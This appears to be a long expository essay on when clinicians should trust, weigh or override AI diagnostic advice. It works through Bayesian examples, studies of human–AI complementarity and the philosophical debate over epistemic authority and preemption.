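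The system can change the decision only if the treatment threshold lies between the probabilities of disease that its two possible outputs would give. If the system has not used the finding, the patient who starts at 30% will end up at either 66% or 5%. With a threshold of 20%, the clinician would have treated him anyway, so "disease present" changes nothing, but "disease absent" would stop her. With a threshold of 70%, she would not treat him after either output, so she has no medical reason to run the system.

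Two pieces of evidence can also justify a decision together when neither would alone. If both kinds of error are equally bad, neither the finding (30%) nor the output (33%) justifies treatment by itself, but the two together do if they are independent (66%). Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a similar example of a very rare disease for which neither the doctor nor the AI system is ever confident enough to justify treatment alone. They define the marginal value of an AI system's information as the value of using both sources optimally minus the value of using the human's information optimally alone. They prove that this marginal value can be any multiple of the system's value on its own, from zero upwards. A hospital that compares two systems only by their accuracy may therefore buy the one that helps its doctors less.

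### Good's theorem and how advice can do harm

If advice can mislead, one might think that a careful person is sometimes better off not hearing it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, she is not. Free information cannot lower her expected utility, and it raises it if some possible result would lead her to do something better. In symbols,

average over e of [ max over a of EU(a | e) ] ≥ max over a of EU(a)

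where a is an act, EU its expected utility, and e what she might learn. On the left she learns e first and then picks the best act. On the right she has to pick one act without knowing e. She cannot expect to do worse on the left, because she could always ignore e and pick the act that she would have picked on the right.

The clinician's patients illustrate both parts of the theorem. Suppose 30% of her 1,000 patients need treatment and both kinds of error are equally bad. Without the system's output, she would treat no one, and 300 patients would miss treatment they needed. If the system's evidence is independent of hers and she treats everyone it flags, she misses 30 patients and treats 140 unnecessarily, so the errors fall from 300 to 170. If only 3% need treatment, even a positive output should not change what she does, so she makes 30 errors with or without the system, and the output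 has no value to her but does no harm.

The theorem is about what she can expect beforehand, so a correct and well-understood test result can still mislead her about a particular patient. It assumes that she revises her probabilities correctly, that she then chooses the best act, and that getting and using the information takes no money, time or effort. People who take advice carelessly can violate each of these assumptions.

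If the clinician incorrectly revises her judgment by following the system on her 3% patients because it is usually right, she makes 197 errors per 1,000 instead of 30. Double counting can do as much damage. When the system already fully accounts for her blood value, it flags about 900 out of 1,000 patients with the finding. She estimates each flagged patient's probability of disease at 66% and treats them all, although about 600 are healthy. She would have made 300 errors without the system, so an informative output doubles her errors because she misjudges what it adds. Amin and colleagues describe this reversal with a general model in which the benefit of AI assistance is the marginal value of the information minus a penalty for using it badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger.

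Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment, and that experts spend considerable time reconciling the two. They compare this with having two radiologists read every image, which improves accuracy but is not widely done in the US because of doubts about whether it is worth the cost. They propose advisers that stay silent when the benefit of their best available advice would probably not justify the burden of considering it. This is compatible with Good's theorem, which does not imply that information is always worth the time and effort it takes to use.

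The remaining assumption is that she does what she thinks best. It fails when a clinician distrusts a system but follows it anyway because she fears having to justify an override. She can no longer ignore the output, and the proof of the theorem depends on her having that option.

Good's theorem applies to ideal reasoners, and professionals can fall well short of that ideal. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them contextual information about the case did. This result would be consistent with the theorem if the predictions contained no information that could change the radiologists' decisions. But the same result would also occur if the radiologists used the predictions well in some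 cases and badly in others.

### A model of ignored overlap and misplaced trust

On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a model that separates two ways of misusing advice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who treats an AI system's agreement as confirmation of an incorrect diagnosis. One error, which researchers call correlation neglect, is to ignore how much of the system's evidence one already has. The other is to give the system's output too much or too little weight in general.

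The underlying paper is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, such as a physical principle that bears on an exam question. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI system's cues that the human already has:

λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI system has)

The human and the system each add up their cues into a single score for or against an answer, and the human decides by a weighted sum of the two scores. If both are equally capable, an ideal reasoner gives each score a weight of 1/(1 + λ). With no overlap (λ = 0) she adds the scores, and with complete overlap (λ = 1) she takes their average, which equals her own score. Someone who completely neglects the overlap multiplies the system's score by a number β, which represents her trust, and adds the result to her own score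 whatever λ is. If β is 1, she does not discount the system's score at all.

For such a person, Kong and colleagues prove that assistance from a weak enough system lowers accuracy whenever

λ > 1 − β/2

At full trust, this happens once she already has more than half of the system's cues. At half trust, the overlap has to exceed 75%. Slightly too much distrust can therefore protect someone prone to double counting, and telling her to trust the system fully would do more harm. With a strong system, the same distrust makes her decisions worse because she discards good evidence.

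Their formulas also show that a person and a system may do better together only within a narrow range of system accuracy. Suppose someone is right 76% of the time on her own, trusts the system fully and ignores all overlap. If the overlap is 90%, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the system's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. Below that range the system makes her less accurate, and above it the system would do better without her. If the overlap is 50%, the pair is more accurate than either alone with any system up to about 82% accuracy.

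The harm in this example is small, though. At 90% overlap, she loses only about one percentage point even with the most damaging system. The main version of the model treats both answers as equally likely beforehand, so counting shared evidence twice mostly makes her surer of an answer she would have given anyway. The clinician, by contrast, had a low base rate as her main reason not to treat, and counting the blood value twice was enough to outweigh it. Overlap therefore deserves the most attention when the condition is rare, as it often is in screening.

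MIT's announcement also overstates one result. It describes the pair as doing worse than either would alone when overlap and neglect are high. In the paper's model of complete neglect, the pair can do worse than the better of the two would alone, but never worse than both.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model's help. The analysis covers 315 people and 2,199 answers. The AI's help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but people gave its information only a little over a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. People using GPT-4o reached 85% accuracy, while GPT-4o alone reached 88%. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, people and the model together did about as well as the model alone.

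These data support the half of the model that concerns trust. Estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the levels at which double counting does harm, and the data ruled out complete neglect of overlap. So the study gives no direct evidence that ignoring overlap harms real decisions. Overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to nearly nothing in moral reasoning. It could well be higher between a clinician and a system that work from the same scan and record than between a member of the public and a chatbot answering physics questions, but that needs measuring.

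Kong and colleagues also simulated people with better-calibrated trust. When a person and the AI disagreed, their rule chose the answer more likely to be correct, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than theirs. With Llama, its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the participants'. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the participants could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, while the rule used only confidence and past accuracy. If they are right, a mediocre adviser's track record is a poor substitute for examining its answers.

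### Broken legs

A clinician cannot do a calculation for each of her thousands of patients, so she needs a policy on when to override advice. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this problem in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his example, a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and habits to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a high probability. But his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, and nobody sensible would stick to the formula after hearing this.

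The broken leg justifies overriding the formula because it greatly affects the outcome and the formula almost certainly doesn't include it. Such events are too rare for a formula built on past cases to account for them. A broken leg is also easy to verify. A vague sense that the professor looks tired would be a much worse reason, since people often sense such things and the formula may already reflect them through his habits.

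The clinician's patient at 3% is a mild version of this. Her finding cuts the odds of disease by a factor of about 3.6, and the system has not used it, so the risk after a positive output is 12%. That is below the treatment threshold of 20%, so she should override. If the system had used her finding, the risk would be 33% and she should treat. So before she calls her finding a broken leg, she should ask whether the system had that information. This assumes that she may weigh her own finding against the verdict of a system more accurate than she is, which some philosophers deny ("May an adviser's verdict replace one's own reasons?").

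The existence of broken-leg exceptions does not by itself justify a policy of looking for them. A clinician who overrides a system whenever she thinks she has spotted an exception will sometimes be right, but she will also see exceptions that are not there, each time replacing a correct output with her own mistake. If the errors are equally serious, the policy improves decisions overall only when she spots more real exceptions than imagined ones.

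### When a person and an AI system beat the system alone

*Beyond AI advice* also gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser:

π = p_H × p_A + p_H × (1 − p_A) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_A × HR

Here p_H and p_A are the accuracies of the human and the AI system working alone. HR (hit rate) and FAR (false alarm rate) are again the rates at which she follows correct and incorrect advice, but here they count only cases where the advice contradicts her own answer. The three terms cover cases where both are right, where she rightly rejects the advice, and where she rightly accepts it. The formula assumes that each question has two possible answers, that her errors and the system's are independent, and that she never changes an answer that matches the advice.

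Suppose that she is right 70% of the time and the system 85%. Out of 1,000 cases, they divide up as follows:

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 595 | 105 |
| **Human wrong** | 255 | 45 |

The system alone gets 850 right. The pair starts with the 595 cases where both are right, and has to gain more than 255 from the 360 disagreements to do better. If she rejects half of the wrong advice that contradicts her correct answers, she saves about 52 of the 105 cases in the top right. She can therefore afford to lose at most 52 of the 255 cases where the system is right and she is wrong. So she has to accept more than 79% of the correct advice that contradicts her. In general, the pair beats the system alone when

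HR > 1 − [p_H × (1 − p_A) × (1 − FAR)] / [(1 − p_H) × p_A]

This is hard to do, because she has to accept the advice in nearly four out of five cases where she is wrong while rejecting it in half of those where she is right. Even if she rejected every piece of wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer of hers, she would still have to accept 59% of the correct advice. If she cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice, she accepts both at the same rate, and the best she can do with a system more accurate than she is is to accept all its advice and match its accuracy.

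The condition is harder to meet if she and the system tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose she is right and the system wrong in only 50 cases out of 1,000, while the system is right and she is wrong in 200. She is still right 70% of the time overall, and the system 85%. If she rejects half of the wrong advice, she corrects only 25 cases, so she has to accept more than 87.5% of the correct advice to meet the condition. Sharing evidence probably has this effect, since people who rely on the same cues tend to be misled by the same ones.

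Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases and rejected incorrect advice in 80%. With the accuracies in the example, someone who behaved like this would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 70% alone and 85% for the system. To beat the system while still rejecting 80% of incorrect advice, she would have to accept more than about 67% of the correct advice that contradicted her, roughly twice the rate in the datasets. A later section, "Do people who work with AI still judge for themselves?", covers experiments on why people find this so hard.

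Specialists show a similar pattern. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) studied doctors diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans with an AI system. They did better with the system than without it but worse than the system alone, because they relied on it too little. Feedback on their own and the system's performance brought no significant improvement.

### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

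The difficulty arises because one person has to judge both the case and the advice. *Beyond AI advice* proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree" so that nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI system. A person and the system judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

If all errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, this amounts to a majority vote of three. A little algebra shows that it beats the AI system alone when

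[p_H / (1 − p_H)]² > p_A / (1 − p_A)

With the accuracies above, the left side is (7/3)² = 5.4 and the right side is 5.7, so the tree is slightly less accurate than the system, at 84.7% against 85%. It doesn't require anyone to recognise bad advice, but it needs a second person in 36% of cases.

The comparison in *Beyond AI advice* used more than 41,000 existing judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers built the trees afterwards by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice. The trees were more accurate than people with an AI adviser in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In four of the datasets, some people had also received explanations with the advice. The trees did better than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons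 and worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

The gain came from cases where the system was right and the first person was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the system in 71% of these, about twice as often as advised people changed their minds. But when the system was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. If the errors had been independent, tie-breakers would have been about equally accurate whether the system was right or wrong. The gap between 71% and 47% suggests that people tend to err on the same cases as the system, so keeping judgments separate doesn't make the errors independent. The trees did better mainly because the system was right in 77% of cases.

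When the system was wrong, the trees were about 12 points less accurate than advised people. A hospital that mainly fears an AI error nobody catches might reasonably prefer advice, even if overall accuracy is somewhat lower. Trees also need a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Beyond AI advice* suggests giving that role to senior experts, who would then see only the disputed cases while less experienced colleagues handled the rest. Trees helped the least accurate third of participants most, raising their accuracy by 8 points more than advice did, compared with about 2 points more for the most accurate third. No hospital ran the procedure, so it is unclear how tie-breakers would behave if they knew that a colleague and an AI system had disagreed.

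### Formal conditions for doing better than either alone

Researchers call it complementarity or synergy when a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set out to find exactly when this happens, without assuming independent errors or any particular way of thinking. For each case, they record whether the human's first judgment, the AI output and the final decision were right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, "101" is a case where the human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human kept her answer.

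If the final decision departs from the two answers only when they disagree, synergy requires two conditions, which together also guarantee it:

Human Correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Algorithmic Correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100)

The first condition, Human Correction, requires the human to be right more often than not when the final decision follows the human against the AI. The second is the same requirement with the roles reversed. The pair also needs the first condition to beat the AI alone. If errors are independent, it reduces to the condition on the hit rate above, so the 79% in the example is one instance of it. If the AI is more accurate than the human, only Human Correction needs checking, because the second condition then follows.

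This gives Meehl's problem a precise answer. The clinician has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides the system, so sometimes catching a broken leg isn't enough.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to data from seven studies in which clinicians judged a case, saw AI advice and then made a final decision. Synergy occurred in three, and in all three the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. The largest gain was for spinal X-rays, where orthopaedists scored 79%, the AI 78% and the two together 88%. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed. Seven studies are too few to establish a rule, several used simulated AI, and the colonoscopy videos in one of the three with synergy also appear in *Beyond AI advice*. But the pattern fits the arithmetic, since a more accurate system leaves people fewer mistakes to correct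 and more chances to reject correct advice.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system can make people rely on it so much that they stop correcting it. Their counts point to a different explanation. In the study of knee scans, radiologists gave up a correct answer 21 times but kept an incorrect one 238 times. In the other three studies without synergy, clinicians also kept their own mistakes at least five times as often as they adopted the system's. They overruled the system quite often when it was wrong, but even more often when it was right. Training them to be more sceptical of it would probably have made their results worse.

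The assumption about agreement also failed in the X-ray study. In 26 cases the orthopaedists gave a final answer that both they and the AI had at first rejected, and 16 of those answers were wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore prove a more general condition, that the gains from correcting each other must exceed any net loss from abandoning answers on which both agreed. The X-ray team still came out well ahead, because its corrections in both directions were so often right.

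A hospital can check Human Correction in its own records by following up cases in which a clinician overrode the system and counting how often she was right. The 50% mark assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If they aren't, the treatment threshold shows how to adjust it. If missing the disease is four times as bad as treating unnecessarily, the threshold is 20%. Overriding "disease present" is then worthwhile only if more than 80% of the patients the clinician leaves untreated are healthy, while overriding "disease absent" is worthwhile if more than 20% of those she treats are ill. Counting the two kinds of override together could make a careful clinician look reckless, because most of the patients she treats against the system's advice may be healthy.

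## May an adviser's verdict replace one's own reasons?

The clinician had good reason to override the system for the patient whose risk she put at 3%, but only if she may weigh her own finding against the verdict of a system more accurate than she is. Philosophers who accept preemption think she may not, because they hold that an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons on the question. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one weighty reason that she should combine with her own.

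The clinician's choice between preemption and weighing the total evidence can decide whether a patient has an operation. Suppose that the patient is as likely as not to have a disease, that a system is right in 90% of cases, and that the clinician's own examination is right in 70%, independently of the system. The system reports that the disease is present. If her examination agrees, the odds of disease are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, or about 95%. If it disagrees, they are 9 × 3/7, or nearly 4 to 1, which is about 79%. Under preemption, she sets her examination aside and stays at 90% in both cases. If the operation is worth its risks only when the probability of disease is above 85%, a preemptionist would recommend it even after a conflicting examination, but someone who weighs the total evidence would not.

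### From orders to beliefs

Preemption began as a theory of practical authority, the kind that entitles some people to tell others what to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to someone else's could be justified. His answer, the "service conception", is roughly that a person has authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following her directives than by relying on their own judgment.

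Suppose a fire chief orders a crew out of a building, but one firefighter thinks the floor will hold for another five minutes. If he treats the order as one more reason, he has to weigh it against his view of the floor, and he may stay. But weighing such things for the crew is the chief's job, and she has reports from every side of the building. He benefits little from her knowledge if he insists on deciding for himself before he obeys.

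Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that the book was meant to show that belief on authority can be rational even for people who value autonomy. Jäger's (2022) survey of the debate, *Epistemic Authority*, sets out Zagzebski's two steps. First, someone should take another person as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the other believes than by working it out herself. Second, once she has judged this, the fact that the authority believes something replaces her other reasons for or against believing it. She remains autonomous in choosing whom to believe, much like the radiologist who had her own reasons for accepting a policy of deferring.

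Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that preemption is central to authority but argues that Zagzebski ignores important differences between orders and beliefs. Jäger mentions one such difference, which Benjamin McMyler has pointed out. People can obey an order without trusting that it is right, but they cannot believe an authority without trusting that what she says is true. An order to use a particular staircase can be worth following merely because everybody has to leave by the same one. The case for preemption about beliefs depends heavily on accuracy, because a belief needs to be probably true.

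### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's central argument, which she takes from Raz, is about accuracy. It can be set out in four steps:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than the person who consults her.
2. If that person mixes her own reasons with the authority's verdict, she will be right less often than the authority.
3. She should form her belief in the way that makes her right most often.
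4. So she should let the verdict replace her own reasons.

Raz says that if he endorses the authority's judgment, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". A hospital can often check the first premise against its records. The second is harder to defend, because it holds for someone whose own reasons are poor, or who can't tell when they are good, but not for someone who has evidence the authority lacks and knows when to use it.

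Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. For 50 of them, the clinician knows something important that the system doesn't, such as an old operation that left a scar where the shadow is. The system is right about 30 of these 50, and she is right about 49. If she uses her own judgment for these 50 and follows the system for the rest, she is right about 919 patients, 19 more than the system alone. But she has to recognise the 50. If she also overrides the system for another 100 patients because she feels sure, and is right about 40 of them when the system would have been right about 60, her total falls to 899. This is the broken-leg problem again, and it shows that whether the second premise holds depends on which reasons she mixes in.

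Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculations he proposed to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the flight by heart, called this nonsense and, without giving a reason, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. Bocheński did as he was told. This was sensible if his calculations used only facts that the instructor knew better. If he had just heard about a storm on the instructor's route that the instructor didn't know about, obeying would have been reckless.

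### Preemption as a defeater

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version of preemption, in which an authority's verdict acts as a defeater. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for relying on something. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that one's grounds do not support the belief, which may still be true. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are, however vivid the colour.

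Grundmann thinks an authority's verdict undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way. His example is Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein gave up the everyday idea of simultaneity. Her own experience still suggests that two events either happen at the same time or don't. But she can assume that Einstein, a far better physicist, has already taken such experiences into account. If she also counts her own experience as evidence, her confidence will differ at least slightly from his. His confidence is most likely the rational response to the evidence, so hers is most likely irrational.

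The argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence that Einstein lacks, that he is relying on reasons from outside physics, or that the same evidence could rationally support more than one answer. Because of the first condition, it does not apply to the clinician's 50 patients. Hexsel states a similar limit in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*: the authority's verdict screens off a layperson's evidence about the subject only if she has no reason to believe that the authority ignored it.

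Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, has objected that people can give their own evidence some weight and still end up exactly as confident as the authority, if they give the authority's verdict enough weight. Hexsel can't see how, since evidence with any weight should make some difference. But it can happen, as it did with the clinician's blood value. The system had already fully used that value, so once she had its output, the risk was 33% with or without the value. She considered everything she knew, as the total evidence view requires, and reached the same estimate as she would have under preemption.

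In such cases, the total evidence view implies preemption when the adviser has already made full use of one's evidence. Preemption has a practical advantage because a clinician who sets the blood value aside cannot count it twice, as she might if she tried to weigh everything.

### Objections from Jäger, Lackey and Dormandy

Katherine Dormandy considers someone who believes a claim for a good reason and then learns that an authority believes it too. She argues that the person's reason and the authority's belief together support the claim better than the authority's belief does alone. Preemptionists reply that the authority will often have considered the same reason, so using it again would count it twice. Jäger doubts this, because "the authority believes it, partly for reason r" is a different reason from r. But two different reasons can carry the same information, as the blood value and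 the output do. So Dormandy is right unless the authority has already made full use of the person's reason.

Sometimes laypeople can check a claim for themselves. In an example from Constantin and Grundmann, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks at a clear sky and sees none. Constantin and Grundmann argue that this question is now outside the astronomer's domain, because looking is at least as good a method as hers. Jäger objects that she would then also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, which seems odd, since her prediction would have been right. This is less odd if she loses authority only over whether the comet is visible now and keeps it over when the comet will return. Grundmann applies the same idea to medicine. A physician who has studied a brain scan can't overrule a patient who feels terrible pain, because the patient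 has a way to find out about the pain that the physician lacks.

Jäger and Dormandy also argue that preemption separates beliefs from good grounds. The clinician who believes that the disease is present because she saw the shadow would have to base her belief on the system's output instead. Zagzebski answers that people can replace their reasons without ignoring them. Jäger doubts that anyone can keep a good reason in mind and not use it, but Fred does something like this with the look of the widgets. It is important that the clinician keeps her reasons, because she will have to rely on them if the system turns out to have been faulty all morning.

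Another of Jäger's objections concerns understanding. Good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong, rather than drop their own reasons and copy the answer. Jäger calls someone who helps others to reason better, perhaps without knowing the answer herself, a Socratic authority. A preemptionist can reply that the principle covers only what to believe about the question. A junior doctor can take the consultant's diagnosis as settled and then check her own reasoning for the mistake. This gives her a chance to understand, provided someone is willing to discuss the case with her.

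Lackey's best-known objection is about outrageous advice. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. He should refuse, but if her verdict replaces all his reasons, it is hard to see what grounds he has for refusing. Zagzebski replies that he can withdraw his judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply fails because the patient would be relying on the same reasons that her verdict has replaced. That would be like Fred concluding that there is no red light because the widgets look red.

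Grundmann replies that preemption only affects reasons from within the expert's domain. Laypeople may still notice that other experts disagree, that the expert has contradicted herself, or that her claim conflicts with another discipline. If they find no such problem, Grundmann thinks they should accept even an outrageous claim, since true claims can also sound absurd. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people would guess that the gap is close to zero, and they would be wrong to trust that guess over a mathematician.

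Lackey also describes people raised in irrational communities, such as white supremacist ones. They may conscientiously judge that their leaders are authorities, and preemption then requires them to set aside any reasons they have for doubt. Jäger points out that racist leaders are not authorities if the definition requires authorities to actually know better, but he admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong authorities. Grundmann's outside evidence may not help them either, if the leaders are consistent and nobody in the community disagrees.

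Real experts can abuse their position too. Lackey describes a gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients over 30 years, and argues that preemption would oblige a patient to believe such a man when he calls an abusive procedure standard practice. Hexsel answers that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this man is lying about what he believes. That answer works when the patient already has grounds to doubt his sincerity, but she may have none until it is too late. AI advisers raise a milder form of this problem. If a company tuned a system to favour its own drug, the system's accurate record on diagnosis would be no reason to trust its choice of treatment.

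### Letting an expert choose

Formal epistemologists, who study belief with the mathematics of probability, have a precise way to express what it is to treat someone as an expert about a claim q:

Pr(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

They call principles of this kind Reflection. If the clinician treats a system as an expert about the disease and learns that its probability is 66%, she adopts 66%. The formula leaves out any other evidence she has. Preemption corresponds to a stronger condition, on which her probability would still be x if she also took into account some evidence e of her own:

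Pr(q | the expert's probability for q is x, and e) = x

This holds when e is a blood value that the system has fully taken into account, but it can fail when e is a lump that only she has felt.

Even the weaker condition fails for experts who are unsure of their own reliability, whom Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call "modest" in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose Dr Adams is the better of two radiologists but is only 70% sure that she is. A clinician knows both radiologists' opinions and then learns that the better one's opinions are exactly those of Dr Adams. By Reflection, the clinician should adopt all of those opinions, including the 70% confidence that Dr Adams is the better radiologist. But she has just learned that Dr Adams is the better one, so she should be certain of it. People can defer to an expert who has some doubts about herself, so deferring can't require Reflection.

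A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. An adviser who faces two possibilities might always give the true one a probability of 20%. If she learned what her own probabilities were, she could work out the truth, so people can count as deferring to her under the repaired principle. But anyone who let her choose which possibility to bet on would lose every time.

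Their own proposal is that people defer to an expert if, for any decision, they would prefer to let her probabilities settle it instead of their own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. Let S be the policy of doing whatever is best by the expert's probabilities, and a any act that the person could choose herself. Then for every decision and every such act,

EU(S) ≥ EU(a)

where she calculates both expected utilities from her own current opinions. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust: given that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t as well. So if the expert is at least 80% confident of a claim, one should be at least 80% confident of it too, though not necessarily as confident as she is.

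People can meet this condition without copying the expert's numbers. The LessWrong post *Local Trust* describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure but should still be allowed to decide. To put numbers on such a case, suppose Alice reads 300 patients' scans. She is certain that 100 patients have the disease and that another 100 don't, and she is right about all 200. She is 75% sure that each of the remaining 100 has it, but only 70 do. A clinician who must either let Alice decide about each patient or treat all 300 the same way should let Alice decide, no matter how harmful it is to miss the disease or to treat a healthy patient.

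The clinician would do better still if she could see Alice's figures and correct them. If the treatment threshold is 72%, Alice would treat the patients she puts at 75%, but the clinician, who knows that the right figure is 70%, would not. Dorst and colleagues compare letting the expert choose with acting on the opinions one had before hearing from her, not with hearing her and then weighing what she says. So someone can have good reason to defer in their sense and still have no reason to let the verdict replace her own evidence.

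The utilities in the formula are those of the person who defers, so the proposal also assumes that the expert chooses by that person's values. Real advisers may use different values. If a system puts a patient's risk at 35% and recommends treatment above 20%, but the patient would want treatment only above 50%, he should accept the risk estimate and decline the treatment. Dorst and colleagues allow for deference on some questions and not others. Their example is a weather forecaster, whom people trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

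### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Most of this debate concerns people. On one definition that Jäger favours, one person is an authority for another if he is in a substantially better position to reach the truth and she correctly believes that he is able and prepared to help her reach it. Jäger allows that theories and instruments can have authority too, but he thinks people's authority is arguably more fundamental because people produce the theories and instruments. An AI system fits Jäger's definition awkwardly if it is never "prepared" to do anything.

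Rico Hauswald argues for a definition that includes AI systems. He starts with the things people actually defer to and finds that some of them give no testimony or have no beliefs, according to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026). If people can defer to those, a lack of beliefs does not by itself disqualify an AI system. Lange draws the same conclusion from what AI systems already do. Some give useful advice, make fewer errors than human experts in a narrow field, and detect patterns that no person could, so the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. Lange calls these systems artificial epistemic authorities.

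Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions are. But when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. They think questions about trust and the duty to follow superior judgment should then be about the hybrid.

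This fits how patients see things, since they usually consult a doctor who has a system rather than the system itself. But a hybrid doesn't guarantee better judgment. The doctors who read prostate scans were less accurate with the system than the system was alone. And if the doctor passes on every output, it is hard to see what her understanding adds.

Bell proposes to keep the definitions as they are and to treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers when that helps to answer a question, as scientists use models that resemble their subject only in some respects. This seems right for the clinician's purposes. She can let a thermometer's reading replace her guess from touching a forehead without believing that the thermometer is an expert. She needs to know how accurate it is and whether she has information that its reading does not reflect. Understanding becomes important when a case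 is unusual, because someone who understands a disease may notice that a patient is not like the ones she learned from.

Whether an adviser is an authority also depends on whom it advises. Jäger would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A system may therefore be an authority for a patient, a doubtful one for his family doctor, and not one for a specialist. Sara is an easy case for preemption because she knows no physics that Einstein had not considered. The clinician is a harder case because, unlike the system, the clinician has touched the patient and talked to him.

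### Deferring by default

Lange considers whether the outputs of artificial epistemic authorities should preempt their users' reasons, and argues that the usual objections are even stronger for opaque systems. He makes three comparisons with human experts:

- Users may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered their own reasons, because they can't see what it did consider.
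- An expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns people to be careful. AI systems lack such clear signs of failure, so errors and biases are harder to notice.
- People can often reconstruct roughly how an expert reasoned, because they share many of her standards. A doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing to put in their place.

The first comparison is partly a prediction about behaviour, and the ten datasets in the previous section give it little support, since people adopted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. The second fits a system that prints a single label better than it fits a chatbot, which can hedge and point out problems, though its hedges may not reflect how likely it is to be wrong. The third seems the most serious, because it makes a decision to defer even harder to revise.

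Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, which he turns into a rule that one should defer to an artificial epistemic authority unless one of four defeaters applies. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Defeater | Example | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The makers tested it on adults, and the patient is a child | Which patients the makers tested it on |
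| Evidence of bias or recurring errors undermines its reliability | It has misread scans from a new scanner for weeks | Its recent record |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | An equally accurate radiologist reads the scan as normal | The result of a second reading |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions an old operation | What information the system had and whether it used it |

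In many cases, a clinician can apply the fourth defeater to an opaque system without knowing how it works, because they only need to know what information went into it. If the system processes only the scan, its verdict can't have taken into account what the patient said this morning. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can't have taken into account any fact about the patient that nobody typed in or gave it access to.

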